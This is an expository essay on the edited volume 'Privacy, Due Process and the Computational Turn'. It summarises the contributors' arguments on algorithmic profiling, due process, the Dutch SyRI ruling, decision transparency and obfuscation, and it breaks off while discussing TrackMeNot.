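# "Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn" (2013), edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries

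## The book's question and de Vries's opening chapter

*Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (Routledge, 2013), edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries, is a collection of essays about what happens to legal protection when computers sort people by patterns in data. The essays share the question of how people can live with machines that anticipate, profile and classify them. At the time, Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, held the chair of Smart Environments, Data Protection and the Rule of Law in the computer science institute of Radboud University Nijmegen and was associate professor of jurisprudence in Rotterdam. De Vries worked at an interdisciplinary centre on law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

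The book, subtitled *The Philosophy of Law Meets the Philosophy of Technology*, grew out of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a yearly conference in Brussels that research groups from Brussels, Namur and Tilburg founded in 2007. The conference's 2013 programme, *Computers, Privacy & Data Protection* (2013), lists the book, then still forthcoming, as a result of earlier "Reading Panels" there. An earlier panel had already led to a 2011 volume on autonomic computing, meaning computer systems that manage themselves. The panel of January 2013 suggests what the format was like. It lasted a full day, had few places, and required everyone to read the texts in advance.

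Ten people wrote the nine chapters. De Vries's opening chapter is followed by three parts. The first, "Data Science", has one chapter, in which the computer scientist Martijn van Otterlo treats profiling as a machine learning problem. In the second, "Anticipating Machines", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani writes about inferring personal facts that people have not disclosed. The law professor Ian Kerr discusses prediction as a threat to due process in *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption* (2013), and the sociologist Elena Esposito describes web intelligence as a kind of prophecy. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy writes about government through profiles in *The end(s) of critique* (2013). In the last part, "Resistance & Solutions", the media scholar Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examine obfuscation, which means adding misleading data to make profiling less reliable.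 The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops wants people to learn which data led to a decision about them, and Hildebrandt wants them to be able to foresee how others are profiling them.

### Profiling, data protection and due process

The "computational turn" is the shift to making sense of the world, and deciding about people, through large-scale computation on data. In the Routledge volume, the term covers practices such as behavioural advertising, profiling for intelligence services, customer management and personalised news feeds. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy had already made the phrase the theme of a 2011 conference in Aarhus, with proceedings titled *The Computational Turn*.

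Most of these practices depend on profiles. A profile is a pattern that someone finds in data about many people and applies to an individual who seems to fit it. Profiling means building such patterns and using them to classify people, predict their conduct or make decisions about them. Suppose an insurer discovers that customers who refuel late at night have more accidents, and raises the premium of a new customer who does so. She may never have had an accident, but she pays more because of a pattern in other people's records.

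That is awkward for data protection law, which governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. Hildebrandt and de Vries write in their description of the volume that people often equate privacy with data security, anonymity or "unlinkability", which means that nobody can connect two records to the same person. These protections all concern whether data can be traced back to the person it came from. They would do little for the insurer's new customer, who would still pay more even if the insurer had removed every name from its old records before looking for the pattern.

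Lawyers usually use "due process", the second term in the title, to mean that a person facing a trial or an official decision hears the case against them, can answer it, and has an impartial judge. The editors use the term more broadly, for the right to contest how profiling systems categorise people and decide about them. This requires that people can effectively challenge any decision that significantly affects their lives, whether a court, an insurer or a welfare office makes it. They can do so only if they know they have been categorised and can find out enough about how the categories arise to say what is wrong with them.

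### How a program comes to sort people

Machine learning is a family of methods by which a program derives a model from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The two main kinds are supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the examples have labels. A bank might supply the records of past borrowers, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid, and the program adjusts its model until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The bank then applies the model to new applicants. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels. The program is given a measure of how similar two records are, and looks for groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Custers (2021), writing for cybercrime researchers, divides data mining techniques the same way and adds that the patterns they find may be unexpected.

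An invented example shows how much depends on choices that look technical. Six people apply for a loan, and the bank knows two things about each.

| Applicant | Income (thousand euros a year) | Years in current job |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 24 | 1 |
| Ben | 26 | 2 |
| Cleo | 25 | 12 |
| Dan | 58 | 11 |
| Eve | 60 | 13 |
| Finn | 62 | 2 |

If the bank asks for two groups by income, Ada, Ben and Cleo form one group and Dan, Eve and Finn form the other. If it asks for two groups by years in the job, Cleo and Finn swap groups.

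A program that uses both features needs a rule for combining them. A common choice is ordinary geometric distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares, and takes the root. With income in thousands of euros, Cleo's distance from Ada is √(1² + 11²), or about 11, and her distance from Dan is √(33² + 1²), or about 33, so she belongs with Ada. If someone enters income in tens of thousands instead, the distance from Ada is still about 11, because nearly all of it comes from the years in the job, but the distance from Dan falls to √(3.3² + 1²), or about 3.4. Cleo now belongs with Dan, although only the unit of income has changed. Engineers usually rescale their features first to deal with this problem, but to do so they must decide how much a year in a job should count relative to a thousand euros.

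Labels take away some of this freedom. Suppose the bank lends to all six, and Ada, Ben and Finn fail to repay. A supervised method will now pick out years in the job as the feature that matters, but any cut between two and eleven years fits the six cases perfectly. When Gus applies with six years in his job, he gets the loan if the cut is at four years but not if it is at eight. The data don't show which cut is right, so the choice depends on a rule built into the method, such as putting the cut halfway.

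### Extensions and companions

De Vries's chapter, "A parable and a first analysis" (pages 9 to 38), introduces the other contributions and makes its own argument. She had the training for both, with master's degrees in civil law, cognitive psychology and philosophy from Leiden, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's page *Katja de Vries*. She had also already written about how profiling affects people's sense of who they are. In *Identity, profiling algorithms and a world of ambient intelligence*, an article about surroundings that sense and adapt to their users, de Vries (2010) argued that people always experience themselves through some technical means. On that view, a profile cannot simply map an identity that already existed.

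De Vries's chapter in *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2013) shifts the focus from the self to the machine. She describes learning algorithms as partly "epistemological extensions", tools that extend what a person can already perceive or work out, as a pencil or a pair of glasses does. They are also partly "epistemological companions", like a sniffer dog or a guide dog. A companion perceives things differently from its owner, and can surprise the owner and change what the owner sees. De Vries considers this combination characteristic of the computational turn.

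She insists on both because each captures something the other leaves out. The algorithms rest on familiar ways of reasoning and generalising, because people build them. The distance formula that sorted the loan applicants is school geometry, and a patient clerk could apply it by hand. But the results may be entirely unfamiliar. If the program uses only two features, a loan officer can see at a glance why it grouped Cleo as it did. When there are two thousand features and a million applicants, it may put her in a group that nobody has a name for.

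The dogs in the comparison work for different people. A guide dog serves the person it leads, while a sniffer dog serves the customs officer, and the traveller whose suitcase it stops at has no say in its training. Much of the profiling that worries the book's contributors resembles the sniffer dog, in that the algorithm helps the insurer or the agency, and the person under examination faces both. De Vries makes the related point that learning algorithms applied to data about humans can shift the balance of power between the people who use them and the people they are used on. The rights to privacy and due process exist to protect such balances.

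The comparison also has some bearing on who must answer for a bad decision. A bank should probably answer for its model as an owner answers for a dog, including for what it did not foresee. But the comparison can also mislead. A bank that thinks of its model as a pair of glasses will tend to say that its staff decided and the model only helped them see more clearly, while a bank that thinks of it as a dog may be tempted to say that the machine decided. Neither answer is much help to an applicant who has been refused.

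An applicant who wants to contest a model first has to understand it, and de Vries gives two reasons why this is hard. Firms treat their algorithms as business secrets. More often, she says, the calculation itself involves long sequences of operations that are difficult to grasp or represent. A court or legislator can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure helps much less with complexity. An applicant could receive every line of code and every number in the model and still be unable to say why the bank turned her down. A legislator could require simpler models for some decisions, but might then have to accept worse predictions. De Vries (2016) returned to this problem in *Some legal conundrums in relation to machines that produce differences and similarities*, where she asked how anyone can know what goes on in the "head" of a machine.

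De Vries arranges the volume's contributions around two issues. One, which she calls ecology, is how people can coexist with the perceptions of machines. Someone who lives with a guide dog learns to read its signals and when to overrule it, and people observed by a profiling system would need something comparable. De Vries later worked on a practical attempt to provide this. From 2014 to 2016 she was a researcher on a project that, according to Uppsala University's page *Katja de Vries*, produced DataBait, a tool that showed users of social networks which sensitive or commercially interesting facts others could derive from their data.

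The other issue is pragmatism, the rule by which engineers commonly choose whichever algorithm works best. De Vries does not reject this rule, but she asks for whom the algorithm works best, and on which task. The chapter's keywords include "pragmatism 2.0", presumably her name for the rule with these questions added.

### The three robotic dogs and their four lessons

A parable about three robotic dogs opens the chapter and presents ecology and pragmatism in a playful form. De Vries returns to it at the end, with the other authors' ideas in hand, and draws four practical lessons:

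1. When a machine receives general instructions for recognising similarity, instead of a definition of each class, its perception gains a degree of autonomy.
2. There are many ways to make a machine learn or generalise, and none of them works in every situation.
3. It is difficult to tell which of a machine's categorisations are correct and which are not.
4. Whether a solution is good is a political question and not an objective one.

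The claim about autonomy is modest and seems right. Nobody at the invented bank wrote a rule that people with long service belong together, yet one version of the program grouped them that way. The bank did choose the features and the units, and those choices fixed the result. So "autonomy" here means that the designers did not specify the classes and may not foresee them. The classes still depend on the designers' choices, so a bank could not use the word to disclaim responsibility for the classes.

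The claim that no method works everywhere has a mathematical counterpart in the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. It concerns cases that a program has not yet seen. If we give equal weight to every way those cases could turn out, all learning methods have the same average error on them. For example, if Gus is as likely to repay as not, whatever the six earlier borrowers did, then a model that accepts him and a model that refuses him are equally likely to be right. One method can beat another only where the world has some regularity that suits it. The actual world has a good deal of regularity, so some methods can still do well on a wide range of tasks. But the claim that an algorithm is the best is incomplete until someone specifies the task, as de Vries's version of pragmatism requires.

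### What stays political when errors can be counted

The two remaining lessons are more contentious. The claim that correct categorisations are hard to tell from incorrect ones is too general. It holds well for groups without labels, because there is no fact about whether Cleo "really" belongs with Ada or with Dan, and so nothing for the program to get wrong. It holds much less well where the outcome eventually becomes known. An officer can open the suitcase a sniffer dog stops at, and a bank that predicts a borrower will repay finds out when the loan is due. The bank can then test its model on past borrowers whose records it kept out of the training, and count the mistakes.

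Counting the model's errors is harder than this suggests, partly because the bank finds out only whether the people it lends to repay. If the model wrongly refuses Gus, he has no loan to repay, so the mistake never shows up. A bank could learn more by lending to a random few of the applicants the model rejects, and some lenders might find the losses worth it. Without some such test, the recorded error rate leaves out the people who were wrongly refused, who have the most reason to complain.

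Somebody also has to decide what counts as the outcome. Suppose Cleo pays two instalments late and then repays in full. The bank's definition determines whether its records list her as a good or a bad borrower, and the model will learn that definition. Practitioners call the labels they use to train and test a model its "ground truth". A lecture notice from COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's later research project on computational law, describes ground-truthing in medical informatics as "an act rather than a given", and warns that the act may have fatal implications for the reliability of the output. This doesn't make labels arbitrary, since a biopsy is better evidence of a tumour than one doctor's glance at a scan. But the usefulness of a model's accuracy score depends on how well its labels were chosen.

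Even if the definition is sensible and the bank knows how everyone would have turned out, people can still disagree about which model is better. Take 100 invented applicants, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would not. Model X wrongly refuses eight of the people who would repay and wrongly accepts two who would not. Model Y wrongly refuses two and wrongly accepts eight. Both models make ten mistakes. If a bad loan costs the bank €10,000 and a missed good one costs it €1,000 in profit, X's mistakes cost €28,000 and Y's cost €82,000, so the bank will prefer X. The creditworthy applicants will prefer Y, because it refuses two of them instead of eight. Better data would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides agree on every fact. It is the plainest example of de Vries's "for whom?" and the strongest support for her claim about politics.

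The lesson holds in a narrower form. Weighing one kind of error against another is political, and so is deciding who should bear the errors that remain, but not every comparison between models is. If a model Z used the same data at the same cost and made one mistake of each kind, the bank and the creditworthy applicants as a group would both be better off with it than with X or Y. Calling that judgement political would stretch the word to cover everything. Even so, the one person Z wrongly refuses may be someone X would have accepted.

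De Vries's own later wording is closer to this. In a 2016 talk, she said that the quality of a machine's distinctions depends on more than how many correct predictions it makes on a standard database. She said the distinctions also have to work in a living world, and that we should ask what world they create and whether we want to live in it. On this view, measured accuracy can be one consideration among several, which the flat opposition of "objective" and "political" did not allow.

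It also raises the possibility that a prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts, which a count of errors can hide. If the bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model marks as risky, and the higher instalments push some of them into default, the records will show an accurate model. Part of that accuracy comes from the higher interest, so it is no evidence that those borrowers would have defaulted on ordinary terms.

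Other contributors go further and deny that accuracy is the main issue. Rouvroy writes that whether the predictions work is not really crucial for her purposes. She is interested in how they relieve people of the effort of judging and interpreting, and in what is lost as a result. Kerr grants that reliability and efficiency are important goals, but he draws on the presumption of innocence, which he thinks wisely limits what institutions may assume about people without their participation. The presumption does not rest on a prediction that most defendants are innocent, so even a program that identified the guilty correctly nineteen times in twenty would leave open whether a court may rely on it and skip the trial.

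## Prediction and the loss of the chance to answer

The second part of the book, "Anticipating Machines", is about institutions that act on predictions about people. Rouvroy's chapter makes the most far-reaching claim, that governing through profiles takes away people's chances to answer for themselves, and that criticism of the system disappears along with those chances.

Suppose Hanna lives alone on a single person's benefit. Her brother has been sleeping at her flat during treatment at a nearby hospital, and her water use has doubled. An official who visited would learn about her brother, but a program that compares water bills with benefit records detects only that her water use is too high for one person, and predicts that an inspector would discover an undeclared partner.

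Rouvroy calls this way of producing knowledge "data behaviourism". It predicts people's preferences and conduct from data alone, without regard to their motives or to what they would say about themselves. The name recalls the school of psychology that studied behaviour without referring to inner states.

She calls what institutions then do with the knowledge "algorithmic governmentality". By "government" she means any practice of framing what other people can do, so insurers, search engines and schoolteachers govern, as ministries do. Algorithmic governmentality does this by acting on predictions and on people's surroundings instead of addressing the people themselves. An institution may send an alert that triggers a reflex, or remove some options from people's surroundings.

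Rouvroy contrasts this with law as the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described it. For Bentham, a law contains an instruction to citizens and an instruction to the judge to punish those who disobey. Someone who knows both can still disobey and take the punishment. When an inspector fines fare dodgers, passengers can still choose to board without a ticket. A gate that stays shut for passengers whose travel records resemble a fare dodger's removes that choice, and also stops some people who meant to pay.

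### Rouvroy's argument

Rouvroy borrows a distinction from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski. He uses "reality" for the stable picture of categories and probabilities that institutions construct, and "world" for whatever happens, including events that the picture has no place for. The benefit office's reality contains single people and couples but has no place for Hanna's brother, who belongs to the world. When she explains about him, the official may conclude that she is not committing fraud, and may also conclude that the office has defined "couple" badly. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Rouvroy reserves the word "critique" for challenges to the categories themselves. People can make such challenges only while they can see a gap between the world and the official reality.

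Her argument that profiling closes this gap has four premises:

1. Data mining looks for correlations and ignores causes and reasons. An epidemiologist might start from the hypothesis that a polluted well spreads cholera, and collect data to confirm or refute it. Data mining, on Rouvroy's account, starts without a hypothesis and treats whatever correlation turns up as the finding.
2. Nothing outside the system tests the profiles. Institutions judge them by whether they operate quickly, cheaply and smoothly. Each new event goes into the database and refines the profiles whether or not it fitted them, so no event ever counts as a refutation.
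3. The system never addresses anyone. It works on fragments of a person, such as a water reading, and on patterns that run across thousands of people. At no point does it need Hanna's explanation.
4. To contest a decision, people need a delay, a forum, and a person whom the forum calls to give an account.

If these premises hold, critique is no longer possible. People come to treat the database as the world itself, and nobody gets the chance to point out what is missing from it.

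Rouvroy thinks some forms of quantification fit well with due process, such as benchmarking, in which institutions agree on a measure and compare results. Hospitals that rank themselves by waiting times have to agree on what counts as waiting, and a hospital that ranks poorly can dispute the definition. Data mining requires no such negotiation, which she thinks makes it both attractive and dangerous.

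The argument also explains why Rouvroy sets accuracy aside, since none of its premises depends on an error rate. If anything, a more accurate system gives institutions less reason to listen to anyone, so better predictions could make the problem worse. She also doubts that anyone can measure accuracy where an institution practises pre-emption, which means acting on a prediction to remove a person's options before they act. If security staff keep a man off a plane and no attack follows, nobody learns whether he would have attacked. She concludes in a note that the proportion of false alarms is impossible to assess. That seems right for the plane but too strong as a general rule, because a tax office can audit the returns its model flags and count how many are in order.

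Rouvroy defends courts for being slow, inefficient and late, because the delay gives people time to interpret what happened. A hearing brings the applicable norms into the open, where people can dispute them, and requires those involved to recount the facts in their own words. Like the philosopher Judith Butler, Rouvroy holds that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true. Rouvroy considers the autonomous, rational individual of liberal theory a useful fiction that the law has to presuppose, and she is not nostalgic for it.

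She does not really address the harm that delay can do, often to people like Hanna. If the office stops Hanna's benefit at once and the court takes two years, Hanna has time to interpret events but no money to live on. The defence of slowness is much stronger for delay before a decision takes effect than for delay afterwards.

### How far anyone can test a profile

The weakest premise is probably that nothing outside the system tests its profiles. The bank tests its model on records of past borrowers that it held back from training. The model had no part in producing those records, and it can fail on them.

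Rouvroy partly anticipates this reply. She grants that people check such systems, but says they check only whether the systems operate as intended, and that machine learning tests are aimed at data, not bodies. She holds that true validation needs a point outside the system. Held-back records are outside the model, but they still use the benefit office's categories. If officials wrongly recorded a hundred people in Hanna's position as living with a partner, the test will count a model's repetition of that mistake as a hundred correct answers.

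So the argument can still rely on a narrower premise, that the usual test compares a model with the records without checking the records themselves. Even this depends on practice and budget. The office could interview a random sample of households and correct its labels, which would also restore some of the contact with people that Rouvroy thinks profiling avoids.

Her premise about correlations is also too broad. It fits unsupervised methods better than models trained on labelled data. A bank that trains a model on labelled loans starts by asking who will repay, and someone chose the label.

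### The SyRI judgment

Courts can also examine a profiling system from outside. The leading European example concerns SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the system. Municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies could pool seventeen categories of data, including data on work, debts, housing, education and health insurance. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the records against a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more for less probable ones, and people whose scores reached a threshold became potential hits. The foundation then restored the names of these people, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided who deserved a "risk report". The government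 could keep a report for two years without telling the person, although anyone who asked could find out.

Hanna's water bill example has a real precedent. In a Dutch project launched in 2005, years before the SyRI legislation, officials compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their living arrangements.

Several civil society groups and two individual writers sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and that this aim was important enough to justify some intrusion. But it held that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, because they breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate, because the use of SyRI was too opaque and too hard to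 verify. The state announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that Rotterdam and other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

All this counts against Rouvroy's conclusion that the conditions of critique disappear. For nearly two years, between the summons and the ruling, the two sides argued about the system in a forum that its designers did not control, and they argued about more than its error rate. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigrant background.

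The court was much less able to examine the profiles themselves, because the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret. The state argued that people would otherwise adjust their conduct. The judges found that they could not assess what SyRI really was, so they ruled on the legislation without testing the model. They wrote that it was difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. They dismissed the two writers' claims as inadmissible because neither had shown concrete signs that SyRI had processed their data. They also refused to order the state to disclose its risk models, pointing to a separate administrative procedure, and did not decide whether the legislation breached the right to a fair trial.

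No one SyRI had flagged gave an account of anything in this case. A flagged person might still have had a chance to do so later, since officials could not sanction anyone on a risk report alone and had to investigate first. Hanna could have told the investigator about her brother, but she could not have disputed the reasoning behind the visit.

SyRI is an imperfect test of Rouvroy's theory for another reason. The state called it a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and The Hague District Court accepted as a working assumption that it did not yet involve data mining. If so, SyRI was not data behaviourism in the full sense, because officials had chosen the indicators with some idea of what fraud looks like. Yet people had just as little chance to answer a risk report. This suggests that they lacked that chance mainly because the Dutch state chose secrecy.

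Rouvroy's closing pages allow this reading. She writes that the threat to courts and similar forums comes from a way of governing that aims to remove everything that slows it down, not from technology. SyRI is better evidence for that claim than for her premises.

### Kerr and the bad man

Kerr raises a similar worry, starting from the ordinary work of lawyers. In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for morality and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. For Holmes, the law is a set of predictions of what courts will do, and these benefit the person who needs to plan. Kerr argues that this model is rapidly giving way to one in which machines predict what individuals will do, for the benefit of institutions.

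Kerr distinguishes three kinds of prediction by their purpose. A consequential prediction estimates what will follow from a person's own action, as when a lawyer warns a client that a contract will not hold. A preferential prediction estimates what someone will like, as when a bookshop recommends a novel. A pre-emptive prediction estimates what will happen if someone allows or forbids a person to act, and an institution uses it to narrow that person's options. For example, a no-fly list based on predictions keeps a traveller from flying, and because nobody charges him with an offence, he has no trial at which to reply.

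Kerr connects pre-emption with the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's argument that modern societies increasingly organise themselves around foreseeing and controlling risks. An institution organised this way always has a reason to act early. Kerr fears that the apparent efficiency of prediction will justify a move from punishing people for what they have done to restricting them for what they might do. He calls the result "actuarial justice", since it treats people much as an insurer does, according to the risk of their group. The presumption of innocence protects people who are accused, so it would lose much of its force if the state could restrict people without accusing them.

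The law has always pre-empted some conduct. Authorities refuse driving licences to people who fail an eye test taken in person, and judges keep some defendants in custody before trial after those defendants have appeared before them. The presumption of innocence, strictly understood, concerns guilt at trial and has never stopped the police from investigating a suspect. The traveller on the no-fly list, however, faces an inference from other people's records and has had no part in it. Protecting people's participation in a decision is therefore probably more important than whether the decision comes before or after the conduct. This fits Kerr's own reading of the presumption, though he offers no concrete rule and leaves that to later research.

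SyRI was not clearly pre-emptive by Kerr's definition, because it flagged irregularities that might already exist, and a risk report did not by itself take away anyone's options. The Dutch government insisted that SyRI did not predict whether someone could commit an offence.

### Visibility and prophecy

The other two chapters are about how predictions affect the people who live among them. *Abducing personal data, destroying privacy* (Magnani, 2013) starts with abduction, which is reasoning from signs to a hypothesis that would explain them, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles. *Material Cultures and Moral Mediators in Human Hybridization* gives Magnani's general view that human minds extend over external aids, which people use for much of their reasoning. A profile is one such aid, and it lets somebody who has never met Hanna form a hypothesis about how she lives.

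Magnani argues that people in a technological world have a duty to pursue knowledge, because freedom and responsibility depend on it. But this duty has limits. When too much knowledge about people is stored in external things, those people become too visible, and others can stigmatise, exclude or oppress them. Even feeling visible is harmful, since it can make people more conformist. Magnani therefore holds that privacy also protects a person's self-realisation from interference.

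Esposito (2013), in *Digital prophecies and web intelligence*, compares web intelligence with prophecy. A prophecy can help to bring about what it foretells, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. In the Greek legend of Oedipus, an oracle warns a king that his son will kill him. The king has the baby abandoned, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel on the road. Similarly, the bank that charged "risky" borrowers more pushed some of them into the default it had predicted.

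The claimants in the SyRI case described a different, weaker effect. They argued that searching problem districts raises the chance of finding irregularities there, which then confirms the districts' reputation. Suppose that 2% of households in each of two districts commit fraud, and that inspectors check 500 households in one and 50 in the other. They will find about ten cases in the first district and one in the second. The extra inspections produce more findings without producing more fraud, and dividing the findings by the number of checks gives the same rate for both districts. If the inspectors check nobody in the second district, there is no rate to compare. That was roughly the position with SyRI, so its results could not show whether fraud was more common in the problem districts than elsewhere.

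### Where the four disagree

Esposito and Rouvroy describe the technique in almost the same way. Esposito (2022), in *Artificial Communication*, writes that work with algorithms is about predicting instead of explaining, and about finding correlations instead of causes. But Rouvroy thinks algorithmic government targets contingency, the fact that people could always do something else, while Esposito insists that the future remains open. She argues that algorithms depend on the differences people generate by their behaviour and cannot produce those differences themselves. If so, a system that made everyone predictable would presumably have little new to learn. This offers some reassurance about prediction in general, but not much to the traveller on the no-fly list, whose own options have narrowed however open the future is for everyone else. Esposito also worries about relying too much on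 prediction, a concern that Kahn (2018) took up in *Omens and algorithms*, a response to one of her lectures.

Rouvroy and Magnani disagree more directly about conformity. Magnani expects visibility to make people more conventional. Rouvroy suggests that algorithmic governmentality may reduce the pressure to conform, because people can adjust only to norms they can identify. Each may be right about different systems. A driver who knows that refuelling late at night raises her premium can refuel earlier, but she cannot tell what to change if she knows only that the insurer is watching. The Dutch state kept its indicators secret to prevent such adjustment, which supports Rouvroy. But the Hague judges also said that people who do not trust the protection of their privacy are likely to become less willing to give the government data.

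Kerr, Magnani and Rouvroy disagree most deeply about what needs protecting. Kerr and Magnani want to protect individuals from unfair presumptions or from interference with their freedom and self-realisation. Rouvroy wants to protect what she calls "the common", the shared space in which people address one another and become subjects by doing so. She therefore expects little from data protection law, which in her view treats the person as an owner of data, or from tools that only make profiling more transparent. The SyRI judgment complicates her view, because principles of data protection law were enough to stop the system. The judges relied on transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for stated purposes) and data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more than those purposes need).

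## Three remedies: obfuscation, decision transparency and profile transparency

Koops had largely lost faith in the legal principles that judges in The Hague later used to stop SyRI. In *On decision transparency*, Koops (2013) argues that European data protection law, which took shape between the 1970s and the early 1990s, no longer works as intended. Koops, Brunton and Nissenbaum, and Hildebrandt all start from the same imbalance: organisations see a great deal of the people they profile, who see very little of the organisations.

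### Why Koops looks beyond data minimisation

In 2013 the main European law on personal data was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Besides purpose limitation and data minimisation, it required organisations to keep personal data secure and to let people see and correct their data. Koops reviews these duties and finds that they have little effect in practice.

Organisations keep finding new uses for the data they hold, beyond its original purpose, a practice known as "function creep". Data mining adds to the problem because people searching for unexpected patterns can hardly say beforehand how they will use them.

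Organisations also collect more data than they have to. A 2009 report for the Dutch data protection authority estimated that the average Dutch citizen appeared in 250 to 500 databases, and a socially active one in up to 1,000. The estimate is dated and doesn't show how the records were used, but it suggests that consent meant little in practice. Koops, a privacy scholar, admitted that he had no idea what the 500 or so databases contained about him. By then, others were creating more data about individuals than the individuals created themselves. Even when a website asks for consent, few people read its privacy policy, which Koops describes as written by lawyers for lawyers.

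The Directive applied only to data about identifiable people, so even perfect compliance would not protect people from much of the profiling that can harm them, such as the insurer's search through records without names. The right to correct errors is not much help to the insurer's new customer either. She can use it to fix a misspelled name, but not a wrong conclusion that the model draws from an accurate record.

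The SyRI judgment doesn't refute this, because Koops is describing everyday practice, and enforcing the principles even once took a coalition of organisations and a lawsuit. But the judgment does count against his remark that strengthening user control has "a flavour of fighting last century's battle".

### What people would need to see

Koops proposes decision transparency, which means showing people, or watchdogs able to use the information, which data led to a particular decision and how. He develops the idea with a scheme from the accounting scholar David Heald, in which transparency "upwards" lets those in charge observe the people below them and transparency "downwards" does the reverse. Koops mainly wants to increase downwards transparency, whereas obfuscation would reduce upwards transparency.

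He thinks that data protection law has favoured the wrong kind of downward transparency. A bank makes the process visible by publishing a description of its scoring system, and the outcome visible by telling Gus that six years in his job were too few. Gus gets the description before he applies, when he doesn't know whether he will need it, and the explanation once he has something to appeal against. Heald also separates nominal transparency, where information is merely available, from effective transparency, which needs "receptors", people or bodies able to understand the information and use it. Forty pages of scoring rules might be useless to Gus but very useful to a consumer association.

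So Koops wants the outcome of each decision to be visible soon afterwards to somebody who can act on it, though not necessarily the person affected. He suggests regulators, campaign groups and even crowds of volunteers, like those who by June 2011 had found 1,218 plagiarised fragments in a German minister's dissertation. He also cites experimental research on broadband markets, which suggested that giving detailed information to some knowledgeable customers might improve services more than giving superficial information to everyone.

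For online advertising, he proposes a flag on every advert selected using a profile. Clicking the flag would open a page showing the data and the group profile used to select the advert. He grants that on a shared computer this could reveal more about one spouse's browsing to the other than the advert alone would.

### The restaurant owner's appeal

Koops discusses the case of a Greek restaurant owner who wants to sell food in the street during a festivity. A head of state is visiting, and the security services want a "risk-free" zone of one kilometre around the route. The municipality refuses the owner a licence on the basis of a risk assessment that mines sources such as financial, social security and police records. It tells him only that his restaurant is inside the zone and that he was assessed as a security risk, so he has nothing specific to contest.

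To appeal, the owner needs to know which data affected the decision and how much. Koops suggests that the municipality work backwards from the result to the "guilty" data. If it finds a conviction for drug possession from twenty years ago, the owner can argue that an old drug offence does not make him a danger to the visitor, and the municipality may change its decision.

The owner also needs to know the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system refuses anyone who scores 60 or more, and he has 40 points for the conviction, 15 for a late tax payment and 10 for a hygiene complaint. His total is 65, so he would get the licence if any one of the three entries were removed. If the municipality mentions only the conviction, he will never learn that he could have got the licence by proving that he paid his tax on time. If the threshold were 20, he would be refused even without the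 conviction, and an official looking for a single entry that decided the outcome could truthfully report that there was none.

Working backwards is feasible for a simple scoring system. When a self-learning algorithm combines many factors, even the officials who use it may be unable to say which ones decided the result. As a fallback, Koops proposes giving independent auditors, such as a government accountability office, regular access to the system. He hopes they could work out how different kinds of data generally affect the decisions. They might find that old drug convictions sharply raise the scores of applicants across the town, which would support the owner's complaint without proving what happened in his case. They could test his case more directly by running his application again without the conviction. If the result changes, they can tell that the conviction mattered, even if they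 don't understand the calculation.

Koops expects the authorities to resist where public order is at stake. In that case, he mischievously suggests, the refused merchants could ask internet users to investigate the authorities. Someone might discover that an official who will shake the visitor's hand took drugs in the 1970s, or that a police horse, startled by a champagne cork, once kicked someone into hospital. This might shame the municipality into reconsidering, but it would also subject the official to the same unfair inference from an old offence.

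Decision transparency helps less when nobody makes a clear decision. In Koops's example, police cameras that read number plates place a woman's car near a murder. The police look into her, lose interest and keep the data. The record spreads to other police databases without the reasons for dropping the lead, and officers begin to stop her car surprisingly often. She can't appeal against any one decision, because the stops result from accumulated intelligence. Koops proposes tags that would stay attached to such data to make it traceable, but he admits that cleaning her record would be particularly hard.

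### How noise protects a person, and at whose cost

Brunton and Nissenbaum assume that people can't wait for organisations to become transparent. Their article *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* (2011), a forerunner of their chapter, describes how misleading data can confuse an adversary or make it slower and more expensive to separate bad data from good. *How to Obfuscate*, an extract from their later book published in Nautilus, gives the wartime example of chaff, strips of foil-backed paper that aircraft released to fill radar screens with false echoes. The operators knew that a plane was there but couldn't tell which dot it was, and the chaff only had to confuse them until the plane was out of range.

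TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum developed with Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana in 2006, applies the idea to web searches. It sends invented queries to a search engine along with the user's own. It takes its first search terms from news feeds and then picks up new ones from the search results, so different users end up with different lists.

Suppose Vera makes ten searches a day and the extension adds forty. If the search company can't tell them apart, the chance that any given query is hers falls from 100% to 20%, and she can plausibly deny having made it. The paper *TrackMeNot* (2011) states that obfuscation only lowers the probability that a particular piece of data came from the user, and cannot protect that piece of data.

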